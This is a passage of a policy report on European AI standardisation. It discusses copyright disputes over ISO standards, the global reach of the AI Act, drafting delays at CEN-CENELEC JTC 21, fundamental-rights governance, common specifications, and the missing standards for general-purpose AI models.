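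- The 2024 ruling covered harmonised standards, and the Commission never assessed whether the public interest also justified releasing international ones.
- The Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, and offered it to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law does not apply.
- Disclosure would harm the EU's international relations, because the TBT Agreement relies on ISO and IEC.
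- The Commission should have consulted them first.

The argument about the scope of the 2024 ruling seems strongest for an ISO text that has no role in EU law. It is weaker where a cited harmonised standard contains the ISO text, because the Court's reasoning depended on a standard's legal effects, not on who wrote it. Compensation is a separate question, since the EU could still owe a standard's owner money even if the public had a right to read it.

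This conflict was still under discussion in October 2026. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) listed access, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU regulation, among the problems behind the Commission's reform proposal. European Parliament Research likewise found that the case law on free access had complicated the publication of standards. The delay caused by copyright alone is hard to estimate. Orgalim cites anecdotal cases in which replacing a harmonised standard with its latest ISO version took up to ten years, but delays that long must have begun well before the 2024 ruling.

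For AI, the obstacle arises where alignment would matter most, in standards that the Commission cites in the Official Journal to give companies a presumption of conformity. The Court's reasoning on access applies to those standards. Europe can adopt ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance, and sell it, without such a citation. A self-contained European text, like the enquiry draft of EN 18286, reduces the problem.

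The alternative is to compensate standards bodies for lost sales. BusinessEurope wants the revised law to provide a legal basis for compensation if standards become free. Orgalim wants sustainable funding for free access to the legally relevant content of standards, and warns that without proper compensation the single market could become a "silo", cut off from international standards. The amount needed is unknown. Orgalim cites a Commission estimate that industry experts contributed around €1 billion a year to standardisation between 2013 and 2015, but that figure measures the cost of taking part, not the sales that ISO and IEC would lose.

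## The disputes over influence abroad, delay and who sets the rules

The disputes over whether Europe can export its AI standards and whether writing them in Europe has taken too long are partly about facts, and by late 2026 there was some evidence on both. The dispute over who should write rules that affect fundamental rights is more about principle.

### Whether the AI Act spreads

Bradford sets five conditions for firms to carry an EU rule abroad. The table applies them to high-risk AI systems.

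| Condition | What it means | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Firms can't afford to leave the EU market | Probably met for most large sellers, with about 450 million consumers |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU can write and enforce the rules | In doubt while standards and national authorities are late |
| Strict rules | A product that meets EU rules usually meets other countries' rules too | Largely met on the subjects the Act covers, once the rules apply |
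| Inelastic target | Firms can't escape the rules by moving | Met, because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU |
| Non-divisibility | A separate version for the EU costs more than one version for everyone | Varies by product |

Forecasts depend heavily on the last condition. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the Center for the Governance of AI, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of the EU's rules to spread through both firms and foreign laws. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply those rules worldwide.

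In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, Alex Engler expected the Act to have less influence abroad, based on how companies build different kinds of AI. A maker of medical devices or robotic arms wants one production line, so it will probably build every unit to EU rules. LinkedIn can't easily split its job recommendations by country either, because its models learn from one worldwide network of users. But a developer of hiring software often builds separate models for different jobs and regions, so it can follow the Act for its German customers and skip the expensive parts for its Canadian ones.

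Engler thought such a developer might still keep logs everywhere, since logging costs little once the code exists. He thought many companies would limit human oversight and quality management to the EU because they are expensive. If that is right, EN 18286 will be hard to export, because it is entirely about quality management. Under the enquiry draft, a company also decides which AI systems its quality management covers, so it could leave out the ones it sells outside the EU.

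The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu also expect a limited effect. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, cites their point that the EU moved ahead of work on AI in the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Almada and Radu also worry about what would spread if the Act succeeded abroad. The EU based the Act on its powers over the single market, and so treated AI as a matter of product safety. That approach works better for physical injuries than for damage to equality or democracy. A country that copied the Act would import this weakness even though it wouldn't be bound by the EU's legal constraints.

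Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act so far, CEPA reports, and one explanation it gives, from Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, is that the Act is too complicated to copy. But Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as an example of a country whose legislators have followed the Act to a significant extent, and South Korea passed a law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" AI. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American think tank that opposes much EU technology regulation, describes the Act as increasingly part of a package that poorer countries feel compelled to adopt. ITIF considers this harmful, so it has as much reason as the Commission to portray EU influence as strong. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper, describes the effect as less apparent for AI than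 it was for e-commerce and social media.

There is less evidence about companies. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, warns against treating a mention of the Act in a company's policies as proof of impact. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, suspects that the Brussels effect idea overestimates the Act's reach but thinks it is too early to test this. It is still too early for high-risk systems, because providers don't yet have to meet the requirements for them even in the EU.

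Other countries may copy the Act without adopting its standards. Chile, for example, could copy the law and let companies use ISO/IEC 42001 to comply with it. The adoption of EN 18286 in Switzerland or Türkiye is not a Brussels effect, because their standards bodies must adopt it as members of CEN and CENELEC. Better evidence would be a Korean company choosing to follow EN 18286 for its Korean customers, or a regulator outside the European system accepting it as proof of good practice. Without such evidence, influence abroad is a weak reason to write a separate European standard, and the gaps in ISO and IEC texts are a better one.

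Engler also saw a trade-off between control and influence. Links between European and international standards bodies give foreign companies a say, so the EU can insist on rules for AI in products but won't set them alone. JTC 21 has since written most of its main requirements itself, which gives Europe more control than Engler expected but gives foreign companies less reason to regard the standards as their own.

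### Whether drafting in Europe cost too much time

The European Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, until April 2025, to write the standards. Two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission says the main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. These problems arose from turning a new law into a set of standards, and they support the complaint that starting afresh is slow.

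CEN and CENELEC also missed the August deadline, and in October 2025 their technical boards approved an exceptional fast track. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a standard skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next edition.

This shortcut makes the standards less open to challenge. Fewer people draft the text, and national members can no longer reject it after seeing how their comments were handled. A consumer group that finds a serious gap during the enquiry may have to wait for a second edition to see it fixed, while companies already rely on the first. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said the working groups and the public enquiry would keep the process open. They also said they had consulted the organisations that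 represent consumers, workers and other groups in European standardisation.

The fast track was meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one published harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development. EN 18286 was about to enter its enquiry when the boards acted, so the drafting group deserves little credit for it, but skipping the formal vote probably saved time.

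Legislators moved the law's deadlines instead. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if JTC 21 is late again.

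Late standards were only one cause of the postponement. The European Union also cited late guidance, late common specifications and the slow appointment of national authorities. A complete set of standards in 2025 would have helped companies prepare, but some countries would still have had no authority ready to supervise those companies.

The original deadline was also unrealistic. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports a Commission estimate that a standard takes six years to develop on average, yet the Commission had asked for ten areas of work in a third of that time. JTC 21 was fairly quick by that measure, since EN 18286 took less than three and a half years even though the law changed along the way.

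It isn't clear that ISO and IEC would have been faster. ISO/IEC 42001 was ready in 2023, but the European Commission rejected it for Article 17, partly because of its concept of risk. Smith noted that the joint logging standard fell behind the European quality management draft. A European supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 might have saved time, though JTC 21 would still have had to settle the same questions about risk and rights. Comparing how long JTC 21's adopted, joint and European projects took to reach each stage would give a better answer if it accounted for each text's scope.

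Further delays at JTC 21 would also hold up other standards. The European Union wants the Commission to request additional standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and other product laws. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so work on them can't get very far until JTC 21 finishes.

### From sovereignty to simplification

The delays coincided with a change in the Commission's priorities. Its 2022 Strategy presented standards as a way to protect European sovereignty and values. The European Commission (2025) proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and lighten regulatory burdens, while still promoting EU values. A company that wants fewer duplicate tests could cite this programme to argue for ISO/IEC standards. But simplification inside the EU can also mean having one clear European document instead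 of an international standard plus a list of exceptions.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that serves both aims. Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president presenting it, said Europe must "continue to set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". As EUbusiness describes it, much of the proposal is meant to speed up the work, through clearer deadlines, interim documents that companies could use until full standards are ready, and help from other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average development time from six years to four.

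The proposal would also allow more use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions and safeguards. This could help supporters of alignment, depending on the conditions. If an outside specification had to match the AI Act's concept of risk, ISO/IEC 42001 would face the same objection as before. The Commission also wants Europeans to coordinate more closely in international bodies, which both sides can support.

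Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. Even a quick agreement would probably come too late to change much about the standards companies need by December 2027. For AI, the proposal matters more for the next round, when JTC 21 revises its first standards or starts on new subjects.

### Who should decide on fundamental rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the proposed AI Act would happen in private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Other legal scholars have since raised similar doubts. A committee that sets a test for bias in hiring software has to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference matters. Engineers can explain the effects of each choice, but they have no special authority to make these choices for society.

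The European Commission replied to this kind of criticism in February 2026, during the Ombudsman's inquiry. It pointed out that it writes the request, monitors the drafting and checks the final text before citing it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. After the Commission cites a standard, Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

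These checks work best when a draft plainly conflicts with the law. If the Act allows several ways of measuring bias, the Commission has much less influence over the choice, because it accepts that it can't interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. The committee therefore makes some of the most political choices where public control is weakest. Moving the work to SC 42, where the Commission has less power, would weaken that control further.

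Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It asked the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and open the minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups to the public. The Commission responded by citing a 2025 questionnaire indicating that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

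The questionnaire is inconclusive. It came from the committee's inclusiveness group, which is led by the trade union confederation ETUC and has no obvious reason to hide corporate influence. But people who care about representation may have been more likely to answer, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time each person can spend on drafting. The Commission admits it has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A public register of employers and clients, with a record of who edits each draft, would resolve much of this dispute.

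Consumer, labour and small-business groups have a place in the European system. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU helps pay for this work. Its operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, the trade union confederation, but these grants have to cover every field of standardisation, from toys to AI.

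These organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process, and they think fragmented national participation reduces their influence in Europe. According to the European Commission, they also find it difficult to contribute to international standards. These difficulties are a practical argument for keeping the most sensitive drafting in Europe. Anyone who wants SC 42 to write standards on discrimination or workers' rights should also explain how consumers and unions would take part.

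The Commission also defended keeping working documents secret. It argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access covers a harmonised standard only after citation, when the standard gains legal effect, and so doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

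Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The outcome supports reforming the European process more than taking the work away from CEN and CENELEC.

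### Common specifications

The Commission could do some of the work itself. Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows it to adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something that doesn't meet the request. It can also do so if a standard does too little to address fundamental rights. In each case, it can act only if it has not cited a suitable harmonised standard in the Official Journal and doesn't expect to within a reasonable time. Following common specifications gives a provider a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would.

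Supporters of public control can argue that the Commission, unlike a technical committee, answers to Parliament and the courts. Anyone could read the Commission's specifications for free, and the public would know which institution to blame for a bad rule. CEN and CENELEC object that common specifications bypass the consensus of the people who have to apply them, and could separate European rules from international standards. Expertise is also a difficulty for public control, because the Commission has specialists in the AI Office and the JRC, but JTC 21 can also draw on people who build, test and sell these systems.

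In February 2026 the European Commission said it had no current plan to write common specifications, although it was concerned about the delay. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would be quicker but wouldn't give companies a presumption of conformity. In its October proposal, the Commission again treats common specifications as a "targeted fallback".

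That seems sensible for most of the ten areas, where the missing standards largely just need more time. It is less convincing for choices such as how much bias is acceptable in hiring. The Commission could make those choices publicly in common specifications, while a standards committee wrote the measurement methods.

### General-purpose AI models

The ten requested areas concern high-risk AI systems. They don't cover the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers can adapt to many tasks. European Parliament Research found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. The Commission directs their providers to a code of practice instead.

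Providers can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models to give that presumption, so JTC 21 could develop them if the Commission asked. For now, a company that builds hiring software on a large language model may have a European standard for its own quality management but none for the underlying model.

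Research on AI safety gives reasons to want such standards, but also to expect little from them soon. Cihon doubted that market forces would be enough to get the leading laboratories to adopt them, and a presumption of conformity would add a legal incentive.

A committee can standardise a test only once experts broadly agree on what it measures, and methods for detecting dangerous capabilities or deception in the most advanced models are still changing. A standard that took as long as EN 18286 could be out of date before the Commission cited it. A code of practice is easier to revise, so for now it is probably the better place for those tests. Standards bodies could start with more settled subjects, such as terminology, documentation and incident reporting, where developers in Europe, the United States and China have more reason to want the same text.
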